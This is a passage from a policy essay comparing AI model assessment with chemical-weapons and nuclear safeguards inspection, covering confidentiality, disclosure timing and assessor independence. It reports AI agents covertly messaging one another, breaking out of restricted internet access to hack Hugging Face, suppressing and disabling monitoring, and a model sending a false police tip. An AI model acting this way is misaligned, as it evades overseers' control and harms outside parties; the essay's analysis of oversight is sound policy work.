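The company cannot send its declaration to The Hague itself, because the OPCW accepts such information only from a state's official representative.

The OPCW then chooses which sites to visit. The table shows how many British organisations made declarations in 2025 and how many inspections followed.

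| What the organisation declared | Organisations | Inspections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1 chemicals, such as nerve and blister agents | 1 | 1 |
| Schedule 2 chemicals, which have some industrial uses | 9 | 0 |
| Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry often makes in large quantities | 0 | 0 |
| Unlisted organic chemicals made in bulk | 66 | 3 |
| Smaller amounts of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, which the UK reports only as national totals | 253 | – |

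A fifth inspection covered the site at Porton Down where the government stores and destroys old chemical weapons. At one of the three industrial plants, inspectors took samples to check that the activity there matched the declaration. The department reports that all five inspections ended without unresolved issues.

The British government also has the final say on how secret its declarations are. The OPCW tells states to consider the damage disclosure could do to one firm and the advantage it could give another. Inspectors must not record sensitive information they come across by chance if it is unrelated to compliance. A company with a secret production process therefore relies on its government to get it the right protection.

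### What the company's government adds

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member state to pass laws that bind people and companies on its territory. In Britain it is an offence to obstruct an inspection, so a company cannot lawfully refuse one. Some AI developers now have comparable duties under domestic law, but those laws do not require anyone to send the evidence to an international assessor.

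If the company lies about its output, the UK has submitted a false declaration. Other members can demand an explanation, and the UK can hardly tell them to take it up with the company. This gives the government a reason to check what companies tell it. The government must also report to Parliament on the Act every year. By contrast, the UN panel could criticise OpenAI by name in its September brief on the Hugging Face attack, but no government had vouched for OpenAI's evidence or had to respond on its behalf.

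The convention also protects the inspectors and the secrets they learn. Inspectors have much the same immunity as diplomats. The host country may not arrest them or seize their papers and samples, and its courts cannot make them testify about what they saw. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that continue for five years after they leave. The Director-General can punish staff who leak secrets and, in serious cases, lift their immunity so that a national court can hear the case. But the convention exempts the OPCW itself from liability for leaks by its staff.

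The General Assembly resolution that founded the UN panel, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), covers appointments, conflicts of interest and funding, but not immunity or the handling of company secrets. Panel members may have some general legal protection as experts working for the UN. But a developer considering showing them records of its monitoring failures would find no rule on who could read the records, how long they would stay secret or what would happen after a leak.

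The chemical system depends heavily on governments to pass on information from companies. By the end of 2017, one of the convention's 192 members had still not submitted its first declaration, and the OPCW reported that it could not carry out its verification work there. The OPCW had no way to get the information directly from companies.

### What a developer risks by being candid

States have much to fear from inspection, including sanctions and, in Iran's case, air strikes. A company also has to worry about competitors, investors and lawsuits.

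Competitors can learn from evidence that looks harmless to everyone else. If a developer reported how much its models had sped up its own research, rivals could estimate how far ahead it was and where to spend their money. Investors could use the same report to value the company, so a bad finding might make it harder to fund the next model, whereas states don't have to raise money on the basis of their plutonium accounts.

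On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He also alleges that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had told the public about only 27 of these incidents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports these figures and adds that the attorney general's office had served the company with an investigative subpoena on 30 September.

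California's complaint includes evidence that OpenAI chose to publish. In October, the company reported that agents working inside it could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research that found more capable models harder to supervise. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cites both. OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack.

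*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". An allegation like this gives anyone writing a risk report an incentive to be less candid. A good report describes what could go wrong, and if it does go wrong, a plaintiff can use the report to argue that the company knew. Internal documents carry a similar risk. Florida's earlier suit accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

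The civil penalties in the California case could be small. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the roughly 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be about $265,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But a court might count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. California is also asking the court to make the company give up profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which could cost far more.

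Much of the complaint is about what OpenAI allegedly kept from the public, so the suit does not simply punish candour. A company that had disclosed all 80 incidents would have been harder to accuse of misleading anyone about their number. But a cautious lawyer could also advise a developer to investigate less and write less down, which would leave an assessor with less evidence.

Chemical companies face this dilemma less often. Inspectors mainly check whether a plant is helping to make weapons, and almost no plants are. An ordinary company whose trade secrets are protected has little to lose from an accurate declaration. Only 23 of the 241 industry inspections in 2017 raised issues that needed further attention. By contrast, an accurate file on a frontier model will almost certainly contain failures, because testers spend much of their time trying to cause them.

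Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk without hiding the facts. American law, for example, keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of civil suits for damages, although the parties can still obtain much of the underlying evidence in other ways. A similar rule could stop plaintiffs from using what a developer tells an AI assessor, while still letting prosecutors demand the original records. Victims might reasonably object to such a rule, and it would not address companies' concerns about competitors or investors, but it would remove one of their better reasons for refusing to cooperate.

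### Three developers in one average

If an assessor published only combined figures, this would protect companies less in frontier AI than in chemical inspections. The OPCW can publish such figures fairly safely because the 23 inspections with open issues could have taken place in any of dozens of countries. By contrast, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that only a handful of actors had trained frontier models, and that companies in the United States and China developed almost all the leading general-purpose ones.

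Suppose three developers tell an assessor how many times their models evaded monitoring last year. The true counts are 10 for company A, 20 for company B and 60 for company C. The assessor publishes only the average, 30.

Company A multiplies the average of 30 by three to get 90, subtracts its own 10, and learns that B and C had 80 incidents between them. Company B subtracts its 20 and learns that A and C had 70 between them. Since no count can be negative, B knows that C had at most 70 incidents, which is 17% more than the true figure of 60. If A publishes its count, B can work out C's exactly.

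A median would be worse, because the median of these three counts is B's exact figure, 20. Updates can also reveal individual counts. If a fourth developer joins the next year and the average rises to 35, the new total is 140. A reader who has reason to think the first three counts have not changed can subtract the old total of 90 and conclude that the newcomer had 50 incidents.

Statistical offices have long had this problem in industries with only a few firms. They use several rules to decide which totals to withhold. Each office chooses its own limits, and the ones in the table are typical.

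| Rule | When the office withholds the total | Result for the three developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum number of contributors | Fewer than three firms contributed | Publish, with no firm to spare |
| Dominance | The two largest firms account for more than 85% of the total | Withhold, because B and C account for 89% |
| Closeness of the best estimate | The second-largest firm could estimate the largest firm's figure to within 10% | Publish, because B's estimate of C is 17% too high |

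The minimum is often three because, with only two firms, each could calculate the other's figure exactly. Under the last rule, called the p-percent rule, the office withholds the total T when T − x₁ − x₂ is less than p% of x₁, where x₁ and x₂ are the largest and second-largest contributions. Here T − x₁ − x₂ is 10, and 10% of 60 is 6, so the total passes. It would fail if the office set p at 20, since 20% of 60 is 12. Offices often keep their exact limits secret because knowing them would help an outsider estimate a withheld figure.

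Rounding the average to the nearest ten would make it safer to publish. A published 30 could then mean anything from 25 to 35, so Company A would learn only that B and C had between 65 and 95 incidents in total. But readers would see no change if the true average rose from 26 to 34, an increase of almost a third. Rivals and experienced users may also recognise a model from its published test results even if its name is removed.

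The same problem can arise with the British chemical figures. In 2024, only one organisation in the country made a full declaration of Schedule 3 chemicals, so a total tonnage for that group would have revealed how much that organisation handled. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero publishes the number of organisations in each group, but not how many tonnes they handled.

### The unnamed possessor

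Even a government can struggle to stay anonymous in a small group. The OPCW's summary for 2017 lists seven states that had declared chemical weapons. It names six of them (Albania, India, Libya, Russia, Syria and the United States) and calls the seventh "A State Party" at that state's request.

The OPCW has kept to one state's request not to be named, but arms-control groups and journalists have long identified the state as South Korea, which reportedly finished destroying its chemical weapons stock in 2008. South Korea's government has generally avoided confirming this in public.

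Readers can also use published totals to work out the size of one state's original stock. According to the OPCW, the seven states had declared 70,493.571 tonnes of the most dangerous category of weapon, and inspectors had verified the destruction of 67,877.666 tonnes by the end of 2017. The remaining 2,615.905 tonnes were all American, because the other six states had finished destroying theirs. The summary also gives 90.58% as the share of its stock that the United States had destroyed. The remaining tonnage was therefore 9.42% of the original American stock, which must have been about 27,770 tonnes.

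The United States was not hiding this number, but someone with equally good figures for the other five named states could also work out the unnamed state's stock by subtracting all six from the total.

Anonymity may still have been useful to South Korea. A government that has not officially confirmed a programme can refuse to discuss it, at home or with its neighbours. An AI company would probably gain less from anonymity. Once people guessed which company a finding was about, investigators could demand the underlying documents, as California investigators did from OpenAI.

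### Who pays and employs the assessors

Readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust the people who have. Member states pay for most of the IAEA's and OPCW's regular work through compulsory contributions set by a formula. The UN panel relies partly on voluntary donors, and several of its members work in the industry it assesses.

The panel's first report names the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as its funders. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the report does not give the amounts, any conditions attached to them, or individual members' declarations of interest. They say these gaps are not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. Dignum is not hostile to the idea of a panel, since she sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating one.

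Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the panel's 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology companies. The founding resolution allows at most two members with the same employer or nationality, which limits any one company's influence but not the industry's. Oweke, who represented a group of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, adds that governments could not agree on detailed rules and left the panel to write its own.

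Some of the concern is about governments rather than companies. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated.

The United Nations' *FAQ* states that members of the AI panel serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. It adds that the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. This is a strength, because it spares the panel the kind of pressure the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change faces when governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line.

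The disclosure rule is less reassuring. The resolution requires candidates to declare their interests when nominated and to keep the declarations up to date after appointment, but it doesn't require the UN to publish them. It calls for voluntary contributions to be public, without specifying whether a list of donors' names is enough.

The issue came up again in September 2026. On 21 September, the panel released its brief on the attack by OpenAI's agents. Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts".

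The brief does not seem to favour OpenAI. According to the United Nations, the panel concluded that the immediate lesson of the incident was that basic cybersecurity practices had not been followed. It also warned that current training methods could lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide their actions. But a harsh finding does not prove independence, because a donor with money in one developer might welcome criticism of another.

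According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database, while the climate panel keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. They want the AI panel to publish full declarations and set up a committee that can require members to step aside. They would also pool donations so that no government's money pays for a particular piece of work.

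These changes seem worth making, and publishing the declarations would take very little effort. A recusal rule is harder to apply in such a concentrated industry. An employee of one frontier developer has a stake in findings about all its competitors, so a strict rule would exclude that person from most of the panel's work on frontier models. The panel might do better to take written evidence from such people and leave the conclusions to members without a stake. It would lose some expertise in the final discussions, but readers would have less reason to doubt the result.

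### Could home governments answer for their developers?

Defenders of the comparison can reply that the governments of the United States and China could collect the evidence from their AI developers, submit it to an international body and answer for it when something is wrong, as Britain does for its chemical companies.

The United States government could surely require an AI developer to file a declaration, since it has already restricted who may use a developer's models. In June 2026, after a report that people could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own non-American employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disputed the report but disabled both models worldwide. The department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards and worked with federal agencies,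 according to the news outlet Rudaw.

The same episode gives reasons for doubt. Tucker and colleagues, who put the suspension at 18 days, criticise the government for imposing and reversing it at its own discretion instead of through a process set out in law. A developer that expects such treatment has another reason not to disclose weaknesses in its models. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the review was meant to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", so the official who would vouch for a developer's evidence would also be trying to help that developer win.

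Britain also wants its chemical industry to do well, but its national security does not depend on one plant's output. Frontier AI is much more concentrated, and its two leading countries are rivals. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Each government might fear that detailed evidence would help the other catch up, or that admitting a serious risk would bring pressure to slow down alone.

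Rivals have accepted inspection before. Russia and the United States declared by far the largest stocks of chemical weapons, and both let international inspectors watch them destroy those stocks, but they had already decided to give the weapons up. Nuclear weapons are a closer precedent for something that powerful states want to keep, and the five recognised nuclear powers put only selected facilities under safeguards. An AI agreement that followed this pattern would be weakest in the two countries where it mattered most.

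Putting a government between developers and assessors could also reduce what the public learns, even if assessors saw more than they do today. Developers now publish some incident reports and long risk reports without asking their governments to approve each one. If the United States gained the rights that a state has under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it could classify the evidence it submitted and refuse to make it public.

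Each home government could certify which documents an assessor had requested, which of them the developer had supplied and whether they were complete, without vouching for any model's safety. This smaller role would be easier for rivals to accept. Britain's annual report on chemical weapons similarly records which declarations were due, when the government sent them and whether inspectors left with unanswered questions. A certificate would reveal little about what a model could do. If it proved false, other governments could raise the matter with Washington or Beijing as well as the company.

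## The timetable: slow facilities and fast model releases

The IAEA's annual reports suit reactors, which take years to build and run for decades in the same place. But an AI developer may replace a model before an annual report on it appears.

### How safeguards set their pace

According to the IAEA, its staff plan inspections of each state a year at a time and review their conclusion about the state annually. They also send the state a preliminary statement, usually within 60 days of each inspection. States with an Additional Protocol have until 15 May to update much of the extra information the protocol requires for the previous calendar year. The agency's report on 2019 was ready in April 2020, before some of the updates for 2019 were due.

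Inspectors also learn about new facilities long before any nuclear material arrives. The original rule, Code 3.1, let a state wait until 180 days before the material arrived to send preliminary design information, so a government could build most of a plant without telling the agency. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the Board approved a modified Code 3.1. A state that accepts it must send the information as soon as it decides to build the plant or to authorise its construction, whichever comes first. Inspectors then have years to study the design and plan where to put their cameras and seals.

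Iran accepted the modified rule in 2003, but announced in March 2007 that it was returning to the old one. In September 2009 it told the IAEA that it was building an enrichment plant near Qom. The declaration was early under the old rule, since the plant contained no nuclear material yet. But the IAEA held that Iran could not drop the modified rule on its own, which made the declaration years late.

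Once a facility is running, the IAEA checks it most often if a state could quickly turn the material there into a weapon. The agency estimates how long a state would need to make the metal parts of a bomb from each kind of material, assuming the state has already built the necessary plants, tested the process and made the bomb's other components. The table compares these estimates with the detection goals in the 2001 edition of the agency's glossary.

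| Starting material | Time to make the metal parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of either, such as plutonium oxide | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either material in spent fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Most of the goals are close to the longest estimate for the material, but the goal for metal is much longer. A state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish the parts within ten days and would then have almost three weeks before the inspectors returned. The agency may also set longer goals for a state that it has concluded has no undeclared materials or activities, because that state is unlikely to have secret plants ready to process any material it took.

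The goals are therefore a compromise, but the agency set them sensibly, by asking how long a state would need to do serious harm and how often inspectors would have to check to catch it in time. AI assessors could ask the same questions, though they have no table of conversion times to start from.

### Why last month's finding still counts

Inspectors keep an unbroken record of where material is and whether anyone has touched it, so they do not have to remeasure everything on every visit. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge.

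Suppose an inspector measures the plutonium in a container in March, closes the container with a numbered seal and leaves a camera running. In April a colleague finds the seal intact and nothing suspicious on the recording. The colleague can then rely on the March measurement for the April finding without opening the container.

The same reasoning can cover much longer periods. Some reactors run for 18 months between refuellings, so inspectors cannot check the fuel in the core at every annual stocktake. Instead, they rely on a seal to show that nobody has opened the core since they last verified its contents. They check the fuel when the operator next opens the core. Some seals log every opening electronically, and inspectors can read certain types remotely.

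A broken seal doesn't prove that anyone took material, because staff may have broken it by accident or in an emergency. Inspectors settle the question by measuring the material again, which is harder after a long gap in access. RFE/RL's *The IAEA Faces a New Nuclear Puzzle Inside Iran* (2026) reports that former officials expect restoring continuity of knowledge in Iran to be among the IAEA's toughest tasks. Inspectors would start by checking seals and looking for missing material, according to Kelly's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026).

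Continuity of knowledge requires that the seal reveal any interference and that the property inspectors measured stay the same unless someone interferes. Plutonium meets the second condition almost perfectly because it decays slowly and at a known rate.

A hash can easily serve as a seal on an AI model's weights, since it would reveal any change to them. But a model with the same weights can behave very differently a month later, so an intact seal does not show that an earlier finding still holds.

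### What changes between two assessments

Developers often replace the whole model. In its technical report of 26 August 2026 on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI called Astra its next model. By early December, about 14 weeks later, Gray Swan was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic has replaced models at a similar speed. In March 2026, METR reviewed the company's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and by June Anthropic was offering Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

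An annual report would lag behind model releases. Suppose a developer releases a new leading model every January, May and September, and an assessor reports each June on the previous calendar year. The report would cover three models, and the developer would already have released two newer ones.

Further training can also change a model without giving it a new family name. On 19 July, agents running on a second internal model took over parts of OpenAI's research systems. This model belonged to the same family as Astra, but OpenAI stresses that it was distinct because it had gone through different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. That is a reasonable defence of Astra, but it also means that a developer can't assume that a reassuring finding about one model in a family holds for the next.

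A model's behavior can change without retraining if the software around it changes. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would compromise computer infrastructure during hacking exercises. Running the model with ChatGPT's standard instructions and supporting software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. By contrast, moving a sealed container to another building does not change how much plutonium it holds.

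OpenAI presents this result as reassurance about its products, and it is somewhat reassuring. But a business that connects the same model to its own tools creates another arrangement, and perhaps nobody has measured the rate there. An assessor would have to specify which model, instructions, tools and monitoring a finding applied to.

A developer may also use a model heavily without ever releasing it. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. An assessor who began work at each public release would not have examined it.

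One remedy, based on the modified Code 3.1, is to make developers declare a model when they decide to train it. The declaration would be less informative than a reactor's design, from which engineers can calculate roughly how much plutonium the reactor could produce. Developers often have to train and test a model before they know what it can do. But an assessor would at least learn early that the model was coming, who would use it and which tests the developer planned to run before giving it access to tools.

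### The Hugging Face attack by date

The attack shows how much can happen before an international assessor publishes anything. OpenAI was running agents on difficult tasks in an environment that should have limited their internet access. Some agents began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service, and others later broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a hacking test. The table shows the number of days since the first message.

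| Date in 2026 | Day | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May | 0 | An agent leaves a message asking other agents for a file |
| About 26 May | 14 | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | 46 | A security alert leads staff to the messages; they see no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | 54 | OpenAI takes the affected service offline; hacking tests resume two days later |
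| 8 July | 57 | Agents find a new way to exchange messages and reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | 60–62 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | 65 | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
| 19 July | 68 | OpenAI receives an alert about its own systems and connects it to Hugging Face the next day |
| 21 July | 70 | OpenAI tells the public that its models were involved |
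| 26 August | 106 | OpenAI publishes its technical report |
| 21 September | 132 | The UN panel publishes its brief |

OpenAI (2026) posted its first disclosure on 21 July and corrected and expanded it over the following week. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, two independent research firms that OpenAI had engaged, published their own accounts on the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

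The figure of 132 days somewhat overstates how slow the panel was. It starts from the earliest message, which an agent wrote during a training run two months before the attack. The brief took 72 days from the first compromise of Hugging Face on 11 July.

The panel also had little evidence to work with for most of the 132 days, which caused most of the delay. The public did not know that OpenAI's models were involved until day 70, and OpenAI did not publish its full account until day 106. The panel published its brief 26 days later, which is quick for an international body. Even if it had finished the brief overnight, it would have published on day 107.

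An earlier duty to report might have helped, but only if OpenAI had recognised what it was seeing. One team noticed the messages in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't grasp their significance. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The nuclear rules avoid part of this problem because everyone can agree in advance what counts as a broken seal. Even a strict deadline, such as the 72 hours in New York's RAISE Act, does little good if nobody realises there is an incident to report.

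The agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised Hugging Face from 11 July, so anyone hoping to stop them had about three days. Under the IAEA's method for setting detection goals, that would make the goal about three days. This was only one incident, and a more dangerous one might take much longer to develop or unfold in hours. Still, an outside body that reports monthly or annually could not meet a three-day goal. The developer would have to detect the problem, and the assessor would have to establish beforehand whether the developer's monitoring could do so.

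OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July, 58 days before the UN panel published its brief, so a verdict on that model would have been mostly of historical interest. The panel's main lesson, that OpenAI had not followed basic cybersecurity practices, was still useful because it applied to the company's later models.

Anthropic had a much smaller incident in the same month, when its Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked the tip as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). An IAEA statement can also take two months to reach an inspected state, but the agency's inspectors know the visit took place, whereas Anthropic didn't know for much of this period that it had anything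 to report.

### Treaty bodies can be slow too

Defenders of the comparison can point out that inspectors have also faced new dangers that their treaties did not keep up with. In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Novichoks were not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals. In November 2019 the convention's members agreed to add them, and the change took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack. It was among the first changes members had made to the lists.

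That is far longer than the UN panel needed for its brief, but the delay mattered less than its length suggests, because the convention's general purpose criterion already made a Novichok a chemical weapon if someone intended to poison people with it. The OPCW also confirmed Britain's identification of the substance within six weeks of the attack. It took 27 months to extend the detailed duties of declaration and routine site inspection to such chemicals.

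The OPCW was slow to change its rules but fairly quick to reach a finding. The slow rule changes are a good argument for writing AI rules broadly enough to cover a new model on the day a developer creates it. The OPCW's record is less encouraging for findings about AI, because the Salisbury sample was the same substance in April as in March and the laboratories could take the time they needed.

### Faster findings and what they cost

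The simplest alternative to the IAEA's annual cycle is for AI assessors to publish short briefs when something important happens, as the UN panel did in September.

Briefs lose some accuracy and most of the coverage. OpenAI's first post described the stronger of the two models behind the attack as "pre-release", but a week later the company explained that it was a prototype never meant for the public. An assessor who published in the first few days might have warned customers about a model they would never receive. Briefs also respond to known incidents, so a panel that writes only briefs may never look at a developer that fails to notice its own incidents. The IAEA, by contrast, has to consider every state with an agreement each year, including those where nothing seems to have happened.

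An assessor could also date each finding and state what would make it lapse. For example, the assessor might report that a particular model, with particular tools and monitoring, showed no sign of a named capability in tests that ended on 1 October. The finding would lapse if the developer trained the model further or gave it new tools.

The drawback is that readers would often have no finding about the current system. Suppose a developer makes an important change every ten weeks and an assessor needs six weeks for its tests. If the assessor starts on release day, its finding describes the current system for only four weeks out of ten. Cutting the tests to two weeks would raise this to eight weeks. Giving the assessor access four weeks before release would do the same without making the tests less thorough, provided the developer doesn't change the model in the meantime.

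Someone would also have to decide which changes are important enough to end a finding. If every small update did, a developer could escape a bad finding by changing a line of the model's instructions. But if the threshold were too high, a favourable finding could still stand after the system it described had changed substantially. The IAEA handles a similar problem by listing the equipment that is essential to each facility's operation and capabilities. States must report changes that matter for safeguards, and an unreported change can count as an anomaly. An AI assessor could agree a comparable list with each developer, covering the weights, standing instructions, tools and monitoring.

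Assessors could find out about such changes through another nuclear practice, the mailbox declaration. The operator of a fuel plant may send details of its receipts, production and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox every day. Inspectors then visit at short notice on random dates and compare the entries with what they find. A developer could record every new model version and change of tools, and let an assessor check a random sample. The record would reveal a lot about unreleased products, so the developer would want firm guarantees of secrecy. It would also be of limited use unless assessors had the right to make surprise visits.

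Assessors could instead draw conclusions about a developer's procedures, such as how it isolates models during tests, who reads the alerts and who has the authority to stop an experiment. These conclusions could remain useful through several model releases, just as the UN panel's lesson about cybersecurity remained useful.

However, sound procedures do not show that a model is safe, and an assessor can easily mistake procedures that exist for ones that work. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert. Staff investigated and traced the activity to the right test, but then let the test continue. An assessor with a checklist might have approved every step before that decision. Procedures can also become inadequate if a more capable model finds a way around them. A finding about procedures should therefore apply only to models up to a stated level of capability, and lapse when the developer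 trains a stronger one. It should also cover internal research, since OpenAI had not applied its product safeguards to the agents in the hacking tests.

Of these remedies, a dated finding about procedures, with a limit on capability, seems the best basis for regular reports. It requires less frequent work than testing every version, and it covers the part of the system that has to react within days. To find out whether a particular new model is dangerous, governments would still need separate tests and would often have to wait for them.

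All these remedies are meant to help the assessor keep pace with the developer. Nuclear inspectors sometimes make the operator wait instead. For example, welding shut a canister of spent fuel for long-term storage is very hard to reverse, so the operator can be required to wait until an automated system confirms that the inspectors have the data they need and that the data match the operator's declarations.

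Publishing a model's weights is at least as hard to reverse, and a developer could wait for a similar confirmation before doing so or before giving a new internal model broad access to the developer's systems. The assessor would then have time to finish its work. A delay of a few weeks matters little to a company storing spent fuel for decades, but an AI developer could lose its lead over a competitor that had not agreed to wait.

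## Which parts of layered disclosure still work for AI

An assessor has to publish its findings without exposing the evidence behind them. Nuclear and chemical inspectors do this through layered disclosure, which means releasing the evidence in several versions. Layered disclosure combines several rules, and an AI assessor could adopt some without the others.

### Classes of secrecy

The OPCW sorts confidential documents into three classes by the harm that disclosure could do, and sets handling rules for each. In 2024 it also introduced a label, "OPCW Official", for everything unclassified (Melono, 2024, *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*). A missing label now suggests that someone forgot to classify the document.

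The IAEA has been less precise about what its confidentiality labels mean. In 1996 its staff told the Board that "For official use only" and "Restricted" had "never been defined", according to a leaked proposal that McIntosh and Burr describe in *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say*. The staff wanted to release most Board documents two years after the year of issue, but not the annual Safeguards Implementation Report. The Board adopted a similar policy but did not publish it, and by 2015 it had released very few documents.

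An AI developer and an assessor could agree on classes by contract today, but they would need to allow for some secrets becoming harmless much faster than others. A description of a gap in a developer's monitoring is dangerous until the developer closes the gap, and may only be embarrassing afterwards. Instructions for making a virus more transmissible stay dangerous indefinitely. A single two-year delay would be too long for many documents about monitoring gaps and far too short for the virus instructions, so each document should have a review date as well as a class.

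Rules for AI disclosure would have to specify who chooses each document's confidentiality class. In the chemical regime, the state that sends a document chooses. An AI developer with the same right could put every unfavorable test result in the most restricted class, so the assessor needs a way to challenge the choice. The UN's AI panel would also have to write rules for handling confidential documents before it could use classes.

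### How well the layers hold

A confidentiality class protects a document only if its readers follow the rules. The IAEA's restricted reports on Iran often reach journalists immediately. *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (Liechtenstein, 2026) described the report dated 4 June 2026 that same day, six days before the Board officially released it.

The same thing happened on 13 November. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quoted that day's confidential report on a plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared but inspectors had never seen. The Associated Press also had the report and added that the agency did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material.

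These leaks have a long history. McIntosh and Burr recount that journalists obtained a report dated 19 February 2015 before its release on 4 March. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak* reports that in late 2020 Reuters described a confidential report on Iran's plans to install more advanced centrifuges underground at Natanz, and that Iran's ambassador promised legal action.

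In the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), Iran objected that more than 1,000 people, including some who had left their countries' missions, could read the reports on the agency's website for member states. Iran has its own reasons to want less published about its nuclear programme, but having so many readers would make leaks more likely. If each of 1,000 readers has a one-in-1,000 chance of passing a particular report to a journalist, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With 20 equally discreet readers, it would be about 2%.

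More sensitive material has also got out, though not always through the IAEA. In 2009 the US government accidentally posted its own list of hundreds of civilian nuclear sites and activities online. Ploughshares' *Confidential U.S. nuclear info posted online* quotes one expert who called the mistake "probably more embarrassing than dangerous" and another who welcomed the list as a reference work. In 2025 the IAEA accused Iran of collecting and analysing the agency's highly confidential documents, according to an online encyclopaedia entry, *Iran's disclosure of confidential IAEA documents*.

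Iran makes a more serious allegation in *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026), a report from its state news agency, IRNA. Whether or not the allegation is true, the IAEA would struggle to claim today that nobody has ever improperly disclosed safeguards information.

The Board's official releases are disputed too. Iran's safeguards agreement lets the Board publish summarised information on nuclear material if the states directly concerned agree. Iran argues that detailed reports are not summaries and that it never consented to their release. The wording partly supports this argument, but the Board has kept releasing the reports.

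An AI assessor should therefore expect any report it sends to dozens of governments to become public, possibly the same day. It could still write such a report, but should include only what the developer could tolerate seeing in the press. More dangerous details should stay with a few named readers or on the developer's own computers. A leak could also damage AI assessment more than it has damaged safeguards, because a developer that cooperates voluntarily could withdraw, whereas Iran's obligations continue after a leak.

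### Listing what is missing

A published list of withheld material, with reasons, would help readers judge how far to trust what is published. Inspectors are a poor model for this. McIntosh and Burr describe a researcher who received documents from the IAEA's archive without learning that the agency had withheld others in the same series. They also quote Henry Sokolski, the head of a non-proliferation research group, who had seen a nonpublic report on how often surveillance cameras in one country were not working. Readers of the public statement could not have known about these failures.

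AI law is already ahead of the nuclear regime in how it handles redactions. California's SB 53 lets developers redact the safety documents they must publish, for instance to protect trade secrets or public safety. But they must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. METR's statements on redactions go further, because an outsider who has read the withheld material attests to how it affects the conclusions.

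The most useful thing to disclose about a redaction is whether the removed text would raise or lower readers' confidence. A reader can't tell this from an entry that reads "two paragraphs on monitoring, removed for security." If the entry added that the paragraphs would make most readers less confident in the monitoring, the reader could adjust without learning how to evade it. The examples that Anthropic withheld from its August risk report would have needed such a note. The developer could draft each entry, but someone else who has seen both the full and redacted versions has to check it.

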